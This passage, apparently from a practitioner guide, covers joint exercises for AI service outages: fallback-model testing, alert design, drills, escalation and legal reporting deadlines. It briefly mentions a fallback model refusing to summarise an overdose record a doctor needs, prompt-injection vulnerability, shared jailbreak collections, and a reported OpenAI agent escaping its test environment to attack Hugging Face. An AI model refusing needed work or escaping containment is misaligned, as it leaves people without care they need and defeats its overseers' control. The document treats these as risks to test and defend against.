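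The organisers look for skills that seem weak and choose injects that make the team practise them. They begin with subtle hints and move on to obvious signs of trouble. If the team is still stuck, the organisers pause the exercise for less than 15 minutes and explain how to approach the problem. When inexperienced managers fail to tell the engineers which services to restore first, the organisers send that instruction as if it came from the managers.

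In six of the exercises, the organisers also had software that tracked which simulated systems had failed and proposed injects to match those failures. AI wrote some of these injects, and each AI draft specified a sender, recipient, channel and expected response. An organiser had to approve every inject before it reached the players.

The first 15 or so exercises lasted half a day, which was much too short for people to learn the simulated network and then defend it. But small organisations could not spare their directors and managers for more than a day. The organisers stopped working with organisations that had neither an IT department nor an IT supplier willing to take part, because nobody there could use the simulated network.

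The evidence that RéSISTeCC improves anyone's response is much weaker. The organisers who used the software said it made their work easier, but there was no measured comparison. Parenthoën and colleagues have yet to validate their scoring guide, PERCY. They still need to test whether different evaluators would give the same team similar scores and whether the scores distinguish experts from beginners.

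Adapting the injects is also harder with several independent organisations. If the control team gives the model provider a hint at 09:45, the customers get their warning sooner, and the recorded times no longer reflect how the chain would have performed without help. The organisers could adapt the injects freely in a first exercise, when most people are there to learn, and keep the main ones unchanged once they want to measure performance.

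### Practising alone with language models

Joint exercises are too rare to be anyone's only practice. *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) presents a browser version of *Backdoors & Breaches*, a card game about responding to cyberattacks, for people who want to practise alone. The program hides four cards that make up an attack, from the first break-in to the theft of data. On each turn the player chooses a procedure, such as examining a system's logs, and rolls a simulated 20-sided die. A roll of 11 or more succeeds. A 1, a 20 or three failures in a row triggers an inject, an unexpected event in the scenario.

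Language models play the other team members and narrate the attack. A separate assistant answers questions using 77 web pages about the game's procedures. The models are instructed to hold back at first, then ask questions, give clues and narrow the search. They are told not to reveal the full solution until the player has met the objectives or the session is over.

Four graduate students tried AgentBnB for about an hour each. On a five-point scale, they rated their likelihood of using it to prepare for a job interview at 4.25 on average, compared with 2.25 for the card game alone. Two thought it would be more effective than the cards, one preferred the cards and one rated them equal.

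The comparison was hardly fair, because the students didn't have the cards during the study and the questionnaire told them that the card game was designed for groups and required a human facilitator. One student also failed a check for careless answers. All four got full marks on a three-question quiz, but they took it only after playing, so their scores aren't evidence that they learned anything.

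A program like this could help a new duty manager learn the vocabulary before a joint exercise. It couldn't show whether a procedure would work at the hospital, because the outcome depends on a die roll. A language model might also help the simulation cell, for example by playing 30 anxious customers at once. The control team should approve anything important the model writes, as the RéSISTeCC organisers do, because an invented promise that "service will be back by noon" could change every player's decision.

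### Testing the fallback model

A fallback model can return different text from the main model for the same request, whereas an up-to-date copy of a failed database returns the same records. The fallback may also make mistakes that the main model never made. The usual measures of a successful switch, such as speed and the number of failed requests, won't detect these differences or mistakes, so the software supplier has to test four things on the fallback itself.

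The supplier probably refined its prompts by trial and error on one model. Another model may respond to them differently, for example by leaving out the allergy section when a record mentions allergies only in a nurse's note. The supplier should keep a separate, tested set of prompts for each model.

Many AI services let the model use tools, such as a program that looks up a patient's medicines. If the fallback model formats its request slightly differently, the lookup may fail, and the model may write a fluent summary that leaves out the medicines. Tools that take action are more dangerous. Suppose the bank's card-dispute assistant issues a £200 refund just before its model fails. The fallback takes over a conversation that looks unfinished and may issue the refund again. The bank can prevent this by giving every refund a unique number and rejecting duplicates. The organisers can test this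 safeguard by cutting off the main model in the middle of a simulated refund.

**Safeguards.** A fallback model might refuse to summarise a record that describes an overdose when an emergency doctor needs the summary. It might also be more vulnerable to instructions hidden in a document, as in the prompt injection attack in the French exercise. Filters that the supplier tuned to the main model's output may miss new kinds of error in the fallback's output.

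**Output quality.** The supplier needs a set of invented or anonymised records for which doctors have agreed what a summary must contain. By the same arithmetic as for the missing allergies, if the fallback summarises all 300 records correctly, its rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. Only 100 correct summaries would rule out only rates above about 3%. These estimates hold only if the test records resemble the real ones, so they should include long, untidy and unusual cases.

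Doctors should set the fallback's pass mark before they see any results, because in the middle of an outage almost everybody will want to accept whatever it produces. They should also test the main model on the same records, so that they don't demand perfection from the fallback alone.

A test result from March may no longer hold in June, since either provider may have changed its model by then. The supplier has to repeat the full test after every new version and every change to its own instructions. There is no time for the full test during an outage, but checking a fixed set of about 60 records might take only a few minutes. After that, the supplier can send the fallback a tenth of the requests while a doctor reads the first summaries, and then increase the share. Each summary should show which model wrote it, so that the hospital can find the affected patients if a fault is discovered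 later. The supplier needs to run the same checks before it switches back.

### When a test causes the outage

A rehearsal can disrupt live systems. On Friday 13 November 2026, Workday was validating weekly maintenance on its disaster recovery systems when services at the recovery site "unexpectedly connected to Production databases", which hold customers' live data. Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026) quotes this from Workday's notice to customers, which Washington University in St. Louis relayed on its status page. Workday wrote that the connection had left data in an inconsistent state. It put all customer systems at one data centre into maintenance mode, which locked users out.

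Employees couldn't record their hours, look up their pay or finish enrolling in benefits. Workday took the system offline at about 5:15 p.m. Eastern Time and said it had restored service by 11 a.m. on Saturday, nearly 18 hours later. Washington University didn't close its own incident until that evening.

Workday hasn't said how many companies lost access in the outage. Moon (2026), in *Outage at HR platform Workday locks millions of employees out*, reported that it affected employees of thousands of businesses. McGreevy (2026), in *Software company with thousands of Fortune 500 clients joins Microsoft*, put the number of companies at 11,500, but that seems to be Workday's total number of customers. Accounts of the event also differ. Digital Matters calls it a disaster recovery test, whereas Workday's notice describes a routine check after maintenance. A routine check would be more worrying,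 if anything, because people take fewer precautions with something they do every week.

Workday needed to know that its standby systems would work, so it could hardly leave its recovery systems alone to avoid such accidents. The alerts in *Resolved* show that it had been preparing in August to use disaster recovery for the same data centre.

A common precaution is to test on separate systems. Oracle's *Site Failover and Recovery* warns that a true failover is disruptive and may lose a little data, and instructs customers to practise in a test environment. Oracle's *Disaster Recovery Testing* describes the company's own yearly exercise, which avoids customers' production databases. This is sensible for early rehearsals, although a test environment rarely has the load or accumulated clutter of a real one. The separation can also fail to protect customers, as it did at Workday.

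The organisers should therefore check the separation themselves before anyone plays:

1. Give the practice systems their own logins and keys, and confirm that the live systems reject them.
2. Try to connect from the practice systems to each live database, without sending any data, and go ahead only if every attempt fails.
3. Redirect outgoing emails, texts, payments and orders to dummy recipients.
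4. Back up the live data and restore the backup somewhere else to prove that it works.
5. Postpone other maintenance, so that nobody has to guess which change caused a fault.
6. Repeat the connection checks after any restart or update, since either can bring back old settings.

A live failover test can't pass the second check, because it has to touch a live system. The organisers should limit the test to a small share of the traffic and practise switching back to the normal system first.

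Confusing the exercise with a real incident can cause harm, so every exercise message should begin and end with the word "EXERCISE", give the exercise's name and include the control team's telephone number. Callers should say the same words aloud, and simulated news pages should display them across the image so that they remain visible in screenshots. Automated alerts need the label in a machine-readable field, because a monitoring system might otherwise redirect real traffic in response to a simulated fault. The agreed phrase for a genuine emergency could be "REAL INCIDENT, NOT EXERCISE".

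The abort rules should be specific, because people tend to let a test continue when it is going slightly wrong. The numbers here are examples.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A participant has a real emergency | That organisation leaves, and the director decides whether the others can continue |
| An exercise message reaches an outsider | The control team stops all messages and calls the recipient |
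| A practice system connects to live data | Everyone stops, and engineers cut the connection and check the data before they restart anything |
| More than 1% of requests fail for two minutes in a live test | Engineers return the traffic to the normal system |
| The fallback writes an unsafe summary for a real patient | Engineers return the traffic, and the hospital reviews every summary the fallback wrote |
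| The control team can't reach an informed contact for ten minutes | Everyone pauses until contact is restored |

### Briefing and pauses

The briefing can be short. Players need to know the general objectives, which systems are simulated, how to label messages, how to stop the exercise and whom to ask about the rules. It shouldn't reveal the scenario. Anyone who will use an unfamiliar practice system needs time to try it first, or the evaluators will measure how quickly people learn the system.

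In a joint exercise, a pause has to apply to everyone. If the software supplier stops for 12 minutes while the model provider carries on, the supplier returns to messages it had no chance to answer. The control team should announce the pause on every channel, stop a shared exercise clock and announce the restart. Evaluators record the exercise time and the real time so they can exclude the pause from the results.

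### One morning, from fault to recovery

In this invented functional exercise, the players come from the hospital, its software supplier, the model provider and the cloud company. The hardware supplier declined, so the simulation cell plays its part. The software supplier, as the model provider's customer, receives its warning and controls the switch to a fallback model in a different cloud, where it has reserved enough capacity for 60% of its normal volume. The players use practice systems and invented patient records.

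| Time | Control team | Players |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Starts a simulated cloud fault and sends temperature alarms to the cloud company | Cloud engineers begin to investigate |
| 09:12 | A simulated doctor reports missing summaries to the software supplier | The help desk records the call but tells nobody |
| 09:24 | | The cloud company alerts the model provider |
| 09:31 | | The model provider acknowledges the alert |
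| 09:40 | A simulated journalist asks the model provider whether patient data is safe | Two people leave the draft warning to answer |
| 09:52 | | The model provider tells its customers |
| 10:05 | | The software supplier acknowledges the warning |
| 10:20 | Tells the cloud company that heat has damaged some machines | The cloud company asks for replacement parts |
| 10:35 | | The software supplier decides to switch |
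| 11:10 | | The fallback is running at 60% of normal volume |
| 12:30 | The simulated hardware supplier says the parts will take ten days | The cloud company looks for spare machines |
| 14:00 | Confirms that the work has moved to spare machines | Full service returns |

The control team set only the start and end times of the fault and the news that arrived in between. The other times depended on the players.

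The cloud engineers spent the first 24 minutes making sure the alarms didn't come from a broken sensor. Their caution was reasonable, but they could have sent an early warning that something might be wrong. Their alert also named the damaged part of the data centre but not the services running there, so the model provider had to work out which customers to tell.

After acknowledging the warning, the software supplier's duty manager wanted to know how long the repair would take, but nobody could say. The manager had some reason to wait, because the fallback could handle only part of the work and might write worse summaries. The manager also believed that a director had to approve the cost, and finding one took until 10:35.

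The engineers then ran their 60 test records through the fallback. Several summaries listed no medicines because somebody had loaded an old set of instructions and the medicine lookup was failing. They loaded the right set, ran the records again and had the fallback in service by 11:10. If they had tested only whether the fallback responded, they could have started using it sooner, but doctors could have received incomplete summaries.

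At 60% of normal volume, the hospital received 24 of its usual 40 summaries an hour and gave them to the emergency department first. Doctors had to read the other 16 records themselves, which at 15 minutes each would occupy four of them full time. The hospital's players agreed to this within a minute, but withdrew their agreement when an evaluator asked them to name the four doctors.

Full service returned at 14:00, but it was running on the cloud company's spare machines, and the parts delay meant that nothing could replace them for ten days if they failed. The software supplier's reservation for the fallback lasted only three days, so unless somebody extended it, the hospital would have no protection for the remaining seven. The cloud company also had to decide whether to tell customers that it had run out of spares. An exercise that stopped when the fallback started would have missed both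 decisions.

### The debrief on the same day

The debrief should begin within half an hour, before people go back to their email and start to forget what they knew at each point. Players first write down, alone, what surprised them and when they felt least sure what to do. This lets junior staff answer before they hear what their managers think.

The evaluators then go through the morning's events in order, and the players correct the times. At each step, the most useful question is what each organisation knew then. The software supplier's duty manager might learn only during this review that the help desk had heard from a doctor 40 minutes before the model provider's warning arrived. The hospital might learn that the model provider did not know its summaries were urgent.

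People will want to propose fixes straight away. The person leading the debrief should note their ideas and return to the sequence of events, because a group that starts arguing about new software while reviewing what happened at 09:24 may never get to the events at 12:30. Meanwhile, the informed contacts close the practice accounts, cancel any orders that staff placed by mistake and make sure nobody on the next shift is still working on a simulated fault.

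## Testing shared alerts and escalation

People who know about an AI failure may need to help others learn from it, report it to an authority, or get someone to act at once. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, treats these as three separate jobs. The table applies this distinction to the faulty update that leaves allergies out of some record summaries.

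| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the fault and recovering |
| Timing | Continuous | After a defined event, by a deadline | At once |
| Direction | Among companies, researchers and governments | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on who has to act |
| Example | The model provider explains to other developers why its tests missed the fault | A company notifies its regulator | The model provider asks the software supplier to stop producing summaries |

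Suppose a model provider sends all three kinds of message to one mailing list, which its customers, rivals and a regulator all read. Lawyers check everything before it goes out, so an urgent warning takes a day to send. Engineers stop mentioning near misses, because a casual remark might trigger a legal deadline. The hospital's duty manager gets 30 technical notes a week and overlooks the one about allergies.

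The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if sharing can trigger a duty to report. It also expects vague arrangements to produce "low-value noise" for some people and silence for others, because nobody is assigned to receive particular kinds of messages. It points out that requiring companies to report incidents doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond to them. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow reporting rules, but the argument for separate channels still seems right.

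Its account of incident response is less useful for a supply chain. It describes a response led by the developer's own teams, with help from lawyers, consultants and sometimes government agencies, and barely mentions customers. In an outage, the hospital and its software supplier do much of the work of protecting the patient, so a test of alerts has to include both.

### What an alert should contain

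A usable alert answers the questions that a tired duty manager would otherwise have to ask by telephone. In the invented exercise, the model provider learned of the cloud fault at 09:31 but didn't warn its customers until 09:52. It could have sent this alert at 09:35:

| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The model provider's duty incident manager | Nobody can check that the alert is genuine |
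| Affected service and version | Model version 4.1, eastern region | The software supplier can't tell which of its customers to warn |
| Start time | About 09:00 UTC | The hospital doesn't know which requests to check |
| Severity | Level 3 | Every recipient guesses how serious it is |
| Confidence | Fault confirmed, cause unknown | People wait for certainty or assume they already have it |
| Requested action | Test your fallback now and decide by 10:00 whether to switch | Recipients read the alert and carry on |
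| Next update | 10:05, even if nothing has changed | Recipients keep calling the people doing the repair |
| Permitted onward sharing | You may tell your customers | The software supplier waits for permission to warn the hospital |

An attacker might use a false alert to push thousands of customers onto an overloaded or compromised fallback. Recipients should therefore confirm an unexpected request by calling a number from their own directory, not one in the message.

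The fault's start time matters most when quality declines unnoticed. The hospital produces 40 summaries an hour, so if the model provider reports a start time six hours too late, doctors will leave 240 faulty or doubtful summaries unchecked. If one in 50 omits an allergy, about five patients will have an allergy missing from their summaries.

The American AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025, which grew out of the two JCDC tabletops, contains checklists for companies that want to tell CISA about an AI security incident or vulnerability. The items include what happened, how the company detected it, which AI systems are affected and what the company has done so far. Organisers can give these checklists to the model provider's team an hour into a drill and see which items it can answer. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer at that point, and better than a guess that others will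 act on.

The playbook's checklists were written for reporting attacks to an agency that may be able to help. A hospital needs far less detail about how an attacker got in and much more about whether the summaries are safe to use. The model provider should therefore send customers the short alert first and fill in the checklists afterwards.

### A common severity scale

Providers and customers can rate the same fault very differently. If a provider splits its traffic evenly across 50 regions and one fails, 2% of its requests fail. Its engineers may call that minor, but a hospital that depends on that region has all of its requests fail.

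A common scale should therefore describe the service the recipient uses, not the provider's whole business. It needs to cover wrong answers as well as missing ones. The thresholds below are invented. If the columns give different levels, the sender uses the higher one.

| Level | Requests that fail | Errors in the output | What customers do unless told otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 5% | Odd but harmless | Watch for updates |
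| 2 | 5% to 50% | Serious, but only in one known kind of request | Test the fallback and stop that kind of request |
| 3 | More than 50% | Serious, and nobody knows how widespread | Switch to the fallback or a manual procedure |

The missing allergies start at level 3 even though every request succeeds. They drop to level 2 once the provider can show, for example, that the problem affects only records longer than 50 pages.

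Customers should be free to treat an alert as more serious than the sender did, since only they know what they use the service for. Governments have their own scales, such as the US Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which rates incidents from 0 to 5 by their effect on things like public health, the economy and national security. These ratings help officials decide whether to step in, but they are little help to a hospital ward deciding whether to trust an AI-generated summary.

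### Who may pass the alert on

Security teams usually control onward sharing with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. RED restricts a message to the individuals who receive it. AMBER+STRICT keeps it within the recipient's organisation, while AMBER also lets the recipient tell clients who need to know. GREEN allows sharing within a wider professional community, and CLEAR allows sharing with anyone.

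A label that is too strict can stop a warning from passing along the AI supply chain. If the cloud company marks its alert AMBER+STRICT, the model provider can't tell the software supplier, which has to find out from its own error messages. The cloud company may have had a good reason for the label, such as a security flaw that it hasn't fixed yet. It can instead send two messages, one marked CLEAR that describes the effect and the requested action, and a restricted one that explains the cause. In an exercise, organisers can give the model provider an alert with too strict a label and time how long it takes to ask for a different label.

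The labels only govern who may see a message, so a model provider's sales team could follow every rule of the protocol and still use a rival's outage alert to win customers. The participation agreement therefore has to cover how recipients may use alerts.

### Machine-readable formats

An alert that software can read may start a fallback test before anyone opens an email. OASIS, a standards body, publishes the three formats that come closest to what an AI supply chain needs.

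| Format | Purpose | Useful features | What it lacks for AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) | Describing attackers, their tools and the traces they leave | Links an attack to its likely source and targets | An outage may have no attacker, and version 2.1 has only a bare outline for describing an incident |
| CSAF (Common Security Advisory Framework) | Publishing security advice about products | Lists which versions are affected, fixed or under investigation | It centres on vulnerabilities, and a hosted model may change without a new version number |
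| Common Alerting Protocol | Warning the public about floods, fires and other dangers | Has fields for severity, certainty and instructions, and message types for updates, cancellations and acknowledgements | It locates a danger on a map, not in a service, and its standard responses include "evacuate" but not "switch to your fallback" |

The Common Alerting Protocol is probably the best starting point, although it was not designed for computing. Senders could add fields for the model version and the share of failed requests. The protocol's status value for exercises can serve as the machine-readable exercise label.

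None of the three has a standard place for an example of a model's mistake, so the parties can agree to send one as a plain attachment. For the missing allergies, the most useful thing the hospital could send is one invented record and the faulty summary the model produced from it, so that the provider's engineers can reproduce the error.

A first exercise doesn't need any of this software. If two companies can't agree in plain text on what "degraded" means, a machine-readable field won't resolve the disagreement and will spread it faster.

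### The channels that exist

Most customers learn about an AI outage from a status page, an email or their own error messages. The shared channels that companies and governments have set up since 2025 mostly deal with attacks and dangerous capabilities.

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A plain outage doesn't fit any of these categories. A faulty update might count as a weakness that compromises a model's "intended functionality", but the examples given are all attacks, such as poisoning training data.

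The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. It says this has improved their models' security but gives no figures and doesn't report how quickly warnings travel. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, and the list doesn't mention warning customers. SpaceX, which owns the Memphis site, isn't a member, so it and Anthropic couldn't have used this channel to communicate on 3 September. The Forum plans to bring in other AI developers and explore sharing with governments, but this would still leave out hospitals and banks.

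Most information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), such as Health-ISAC, serve one industry, but President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to share AI security threats across all critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive reported that on 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA said a draft memo was circulating among agencies and there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) described the latest progress as an "ongoing policy dialogue". No launch seems to have been announced since then, so it is too early for organisers to design a drill around the AI-ISAC.

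### The clearinghouse and the task force

The White House has two newer bodies that are easy to confuse. One is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that began work in July 2026 after Trump ordered its creation on 2 June in Executive Order 14409. Its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check the ones that companies find and get the most urgent fixed first. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that Gold Eagle brings AI developers, including developers of open-source models, together with providers of essential services.

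The other is a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October. Its role is to coordinate the federal government's dealings with critical infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. The clearinghouse came first, has a narrow technical job and is based on an executive order, while the task force is a group of advisers. The published accounts describe no formal link between the two bodies, but the Defense Department has a role in both, so they may well coordinate informally.

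CISA belongs to the clearinghouse, but no one has announced that it belongs to the task force. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists CISA's director among the clearinghouse's members, and Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes software that CISA and the Treasury launched in August to sort the incoming reports. Experts told Geller (2026), for *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

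They have a point, since CISA ran both American AI tabletops and knows whom to call at many of these companies. But adding CISA to the task force wouldn't be enough. An industry source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said that staff cuts and uncertainty about the agency's future had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) describes a report that calls on the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. That would at least settle which agency an AI company should call first. A drill can easily test how well contacts work now by having each American participant call its government contact and note who answers.

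Both bodies depend on companies being willing to report problems early. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, the clearinghouse's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share what it finds. But in 2026, after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of similar escapes, often weeks or months after they happened (Constantin, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, 2026). Outside researchers had found some of them first.

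On 12 November, the task force discussed national standards for reporting such incidents. Constantin also noted that the 2015 law protecting companies that exchange threat information was due to expire in December. The clearinghouse handles software vulnerabilities, so a downstream customer can't use it to learn that a model is down or writing bad summaries. The customer still depends on its suppliers for those alerts, and they have to build and test the route for sending them together.

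### The alert drill

An alert drill is a short functional exercise that tests only the warning. It can take an hour, so organisations can hold one several times a year. The usual version, in which somebody sends a test message and counts the replies, hides most of the ways a warning can fail. It is better to test five stages separately:

| Stage | Test | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | Give the sender evidence of a fault and time how long the alert takes to leave | Nobody may send a warning until the cause is known |
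| Receipt | Check that the alert has reached the duty manager's own device | A spam filter or an old telephone number |
| Acknowledgement | Require a reply from a named person and ignore automatic ones | Six people share an inbox and each leaves it to the others |
| Understanding | Ask the recipient to explain which service is affected and what to do next | The recipient thinks the fallback is safe, but it uses the same model |
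| Action | Have the recipient take the first step on a practice system | The person on duty lacks the login or the authority |

If one stage fails, the control team steps in so the drill can continue, as it would after a missed warning in a longer exercise. Otherwise, a wrong telephone number could stop the drill early and leave a missing login undiscovered until the next one.

Suppose a model provider sends a test alert to 40 customers. It reaches 38, of whom 34 acknowledge it, 28 can explain it correctly, and 20 take the right first step. Counting acknowledgements would give a success rate of 85%, but only half the customers responded correctly. The largest drop was the eight customers who understood the alert but didn't take the right first step, a problem that a better contact list wouldn't fix.

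The organisers should tell everyone the day and approximate hour of the first drill. Its aim is to repair obvious faults, such as contacts who have left, because the organisers would learn little from a surprise drill when phone numbers don't work. Once an announced drill goes well, they can hold an unannounced one within an agreed period of, say, two weeks. Only the informed contacts know when it will start, and they can postpone it if the hospital has a real emergency. At least one unannounced drill should take place at night or on a public holiday, when the usual people are away.

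Unannounced alerts still need the "EXERCISE" label. Organisers should accept that this makes the test less realistic, since someone woken at 3 a.m. may decide that an exercise can wait until morning. Organisers can ask for only a small response at night, such as an acknowledgement and a correct explanation, and leave the practice switch for daytime.

Drills should also send warnings up the supply chain. In the invented exercise, the doctor's early complaint never got past the help desk. A control team can have three simulated doctors complain within ten minutes and see whether anyone calls the model provider. Few customers called their cloud companies in Cyber Storm IX, so reporting problems upward may need more practice.

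Escalation needs time limits, because people under pressure are reluctant to disturb a senior colleague. If the duty manager doesn't acknowledge a level 3 alert within ten minutes, the caller tries the deputy, and after another ten minutes the director. If each answers 70% of the time, the chance of reaching at least one is 97.3%, but the director isn't called until 20 minutes have passed. It is better to call all three at once, which is quicker, and to agree beforehand that whoever answers first is in charge, because otherwise each may assume that another will deal with the alert.

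### Five handovers

A warning from the cloud company to the emergency department might pass through five handovers: to the model provider, the software supplier, the hospital's IT desk, the department's duty manager and finally the doctor. If each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the doctor gets the warning is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.774

About 77% of alerts arrive, although every organisation could truthfully describe its own part as reliable. For 95% to arrive, each handover would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

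Adding a second route at each handover is easier than finding near-perfect staff. Suppose every sender both emails and telephones, and each route works 95% of the time, independently of the other. Both routes fail with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so each handover succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all five succeed 98.8% of the time.

That result depends on the two routes being independent. If the failed cloud carries one route at each handover, only the other remains and the figure drops back to 77%. If it carries both routes at even one handover, no alert gets past that point. A company that uses email with a chat service as backup could easily be in this position, as the November failure of Outlook and Teams showed. Internet phones can have the same weakness.

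A person can also be the shared point of failure. If the email and the telephone call both go to one duty manager who is in a meeting, the second route adds very little. The two routes should reach different people as well as use different technology. The simplest test is to ban every tool that relies on the cloud service disabled in the scenario and see which messages still arrive.

Fewer handovers would help too. If the model provider warned the hospital's IT desk directly, the alert would not have to pass through the software supplier. But the IT desk may not know that the summary tool uses that model, and the model provider may not know that the hospital exists. As a reasonable compromise, the software supplier could give its customers a link to the provider's alerts and a list of the models each tool uses.

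### False alarms and too many alerts

Pressing organisations to send warnings earlier will produce more false ones. Suppose a model provider checks its service every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and 12 of those checks fall during a real fault. If the check catches a fault 95% of the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, it will produce about 11 true alerts and 87 false ones, so only about one alert in nine is real. A hospital that tested its fallback after every alert would soon stop doing so.

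The provider could repeat the check after ten minutes and warn customers only if both checks fail. If the two results were independent, false alarms would fall to about one a year, and the provider would still catch nearly 11 of the 12 faults. In practice, a broken sensor will still be broken ten minutes later, so false alarms would fall by less.

Sending two alerts is better than choosing between an early warning and a reliable one. The sender can issue an early alert marked "possible", asking engineers only to check that their fallback is ready, and hold the alert that changes what doctors do until the fault is confirmed. If the early alert turns out to be false, the recipient loses a few minutes. This works only if people treat the two alerts differently, so the sender must withdraw a false alarm clearly and promptly.

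Real alerts can overwhelm people as well. Six suppliers could easily have had trouble in the same week in November 2026. If each had sent an update every half hour by email, text and chat, the hospital would have received 36 messages an hour. Each incident should have one reference number, so that software can group the copies and replace old updates with new ones. Somebody at the hospital should read all the updates and pass on only what would change a decision.

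Organisers can test for missed alerts and missed withdrawals in a single drill. They send 30 harmless notices and one level 3 alert within an hour, and time how long someone takes to act on the alert. Later they send a false alarm and withdraw it after 15 minutes. Evaluators check whether everyone who prepared to switch models also stands down, since a hospital that misses the withdrawal may run on a worse model all afternoon.

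### Legal deadlines during an incident

Some organisations have to notify an authority while they are still repairing the fault. The table lists the main EU rules and two US state laws on AI as they stood in early December 2026. A lawyer should check these rules before each exercise and confirm which participants they cover.

| Rule | Who reports | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
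| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms, for major technology incidents | Within 4 hours of classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | 72 hours after the first report, then a final report within a month |
| EU network security directive (NIS2) | Many hospitals, energy companies, cloud companies and others, for significant incidents | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, then a final report a month later |
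| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software products, for exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, then a final report |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, for serious incidents | Without undue delay; a voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the code, regular updates and a final report |
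| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, for critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None fixed |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models, for safety incidents | Within 72 hours | None fixed |

An ordinary outage can trigger the first two rules but rarely the AI laws, which cover serious harm. The missing allergies could count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act if a patient is badly hurt. The model provider would probably learn of the injury only from the hospital, through the software supplier, so a slow warning up the chain would delay both the report and the repair.

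The Frontier Model Forum objects that some reporting deadlines are set as if a company has already found the cause, which leads to hasty and unreliable reports. The objection is fair, but it matters less where the law requires reports in stages. The first EU notices need only basic facts, and a good alert already contains most of them.

It is harder to tell whether the same few people can write the reports and restore the service. Suppose a bank handles card disputes with the model from the invented exercise. It learns of the fault at 10:05 and decides at 11:00 that the incident is major, so its first report is due by 15:00. Full service returns at 14:00, so somebody has to write most of the report during the repair. If the bank has three people on duty and one of them spends two hours on the report, it loses a third of its team for that time.

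The organisers can test incident reporting by adding a simulated regulator to the drill. Participants send their notices to a practice inbox, never to the real reporting site. One person writes the notices from the shared incident log and may interrupt the engineers only at agreed times. The evaluators check whether each notice would have met its deadline and whether the switch to the fallback took longer than in an earlier drill without reporting.

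They should also compare the notices with each other. The cloud company may put the start at 09:00, when the first alarm sounded, and the bank at 10:05, when it acknowledged the warning. Both can be right, since the first is when the fault began and the second is when the bank became aware of it, but a regulator who receives both without an explanation will call during the repair to ask why they differ. Lawyers may also disagree about when an organisation became aware, for instance if its help desk heard from a customer an hour before its managers did. The log should therefore record separately when the fault began, when the first employee heard of it, when a manager did, and when somebody decided how serious it was.

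Shared reporting is still at an early stage in AI. In a research agenda they coordinated after a conference in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as a research priority. For now, a hospital, its suppliers and a bank may have to send similar facts to several authorities on different forms. In a drill, using one agreed fact sheet for every authority could save more time than filling in the separate forms faster.

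## Measuring how the chain performed

In the invented exercise, the software supplier had its fallback running 130 minutes after the fault began. Suppose the hospital's emergency department could tolerate 120 minutes without summaries, a separate limit from the six hours allowed for clearing the backlog. The fallback would then have come ten minutes too late, even though every supplier had met its own target. Evaluators can explain a result like this only if they follow the fault through all the organisations and use the same start and end events for each.

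### Eight common measures

A first exercise needs only a few measures, as long as everyone agrees on the definitions before play begins.

| Measure | Starts when | Ends when | Unit | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The fault begins | Somebody in the chain first suspects a fault | Minutes | Control team's log, alarms, help-desk records |
| Time to notify | An organisation detects the fault or acknowledges an alert about it | It sends an alert to the next organisation | Minutes | Message logs |
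| Time to acknowledge | The alert leaves the sender | A named person at the recipient replies | Minutes | Both organisations' message logs |
| Time to decide | That person replies | Someone with authority chooses to switch, or to wait until a stated time | Minutes | Evaluator's notes |
| Time to restore | Someone decides to switch | Users receive acceptable output again | Minutes | System logs, quality checks |
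| Service lost | The fault begins | Full service returns | Full-service minutes | Request logs |
| Data lost | The last usable backup finishes | The fault begins | Minutes of data | Backup records |
| Output quality | The fallback produces its first output | It produces its last | Share of checked outputs that pass | Doctors' reviews |

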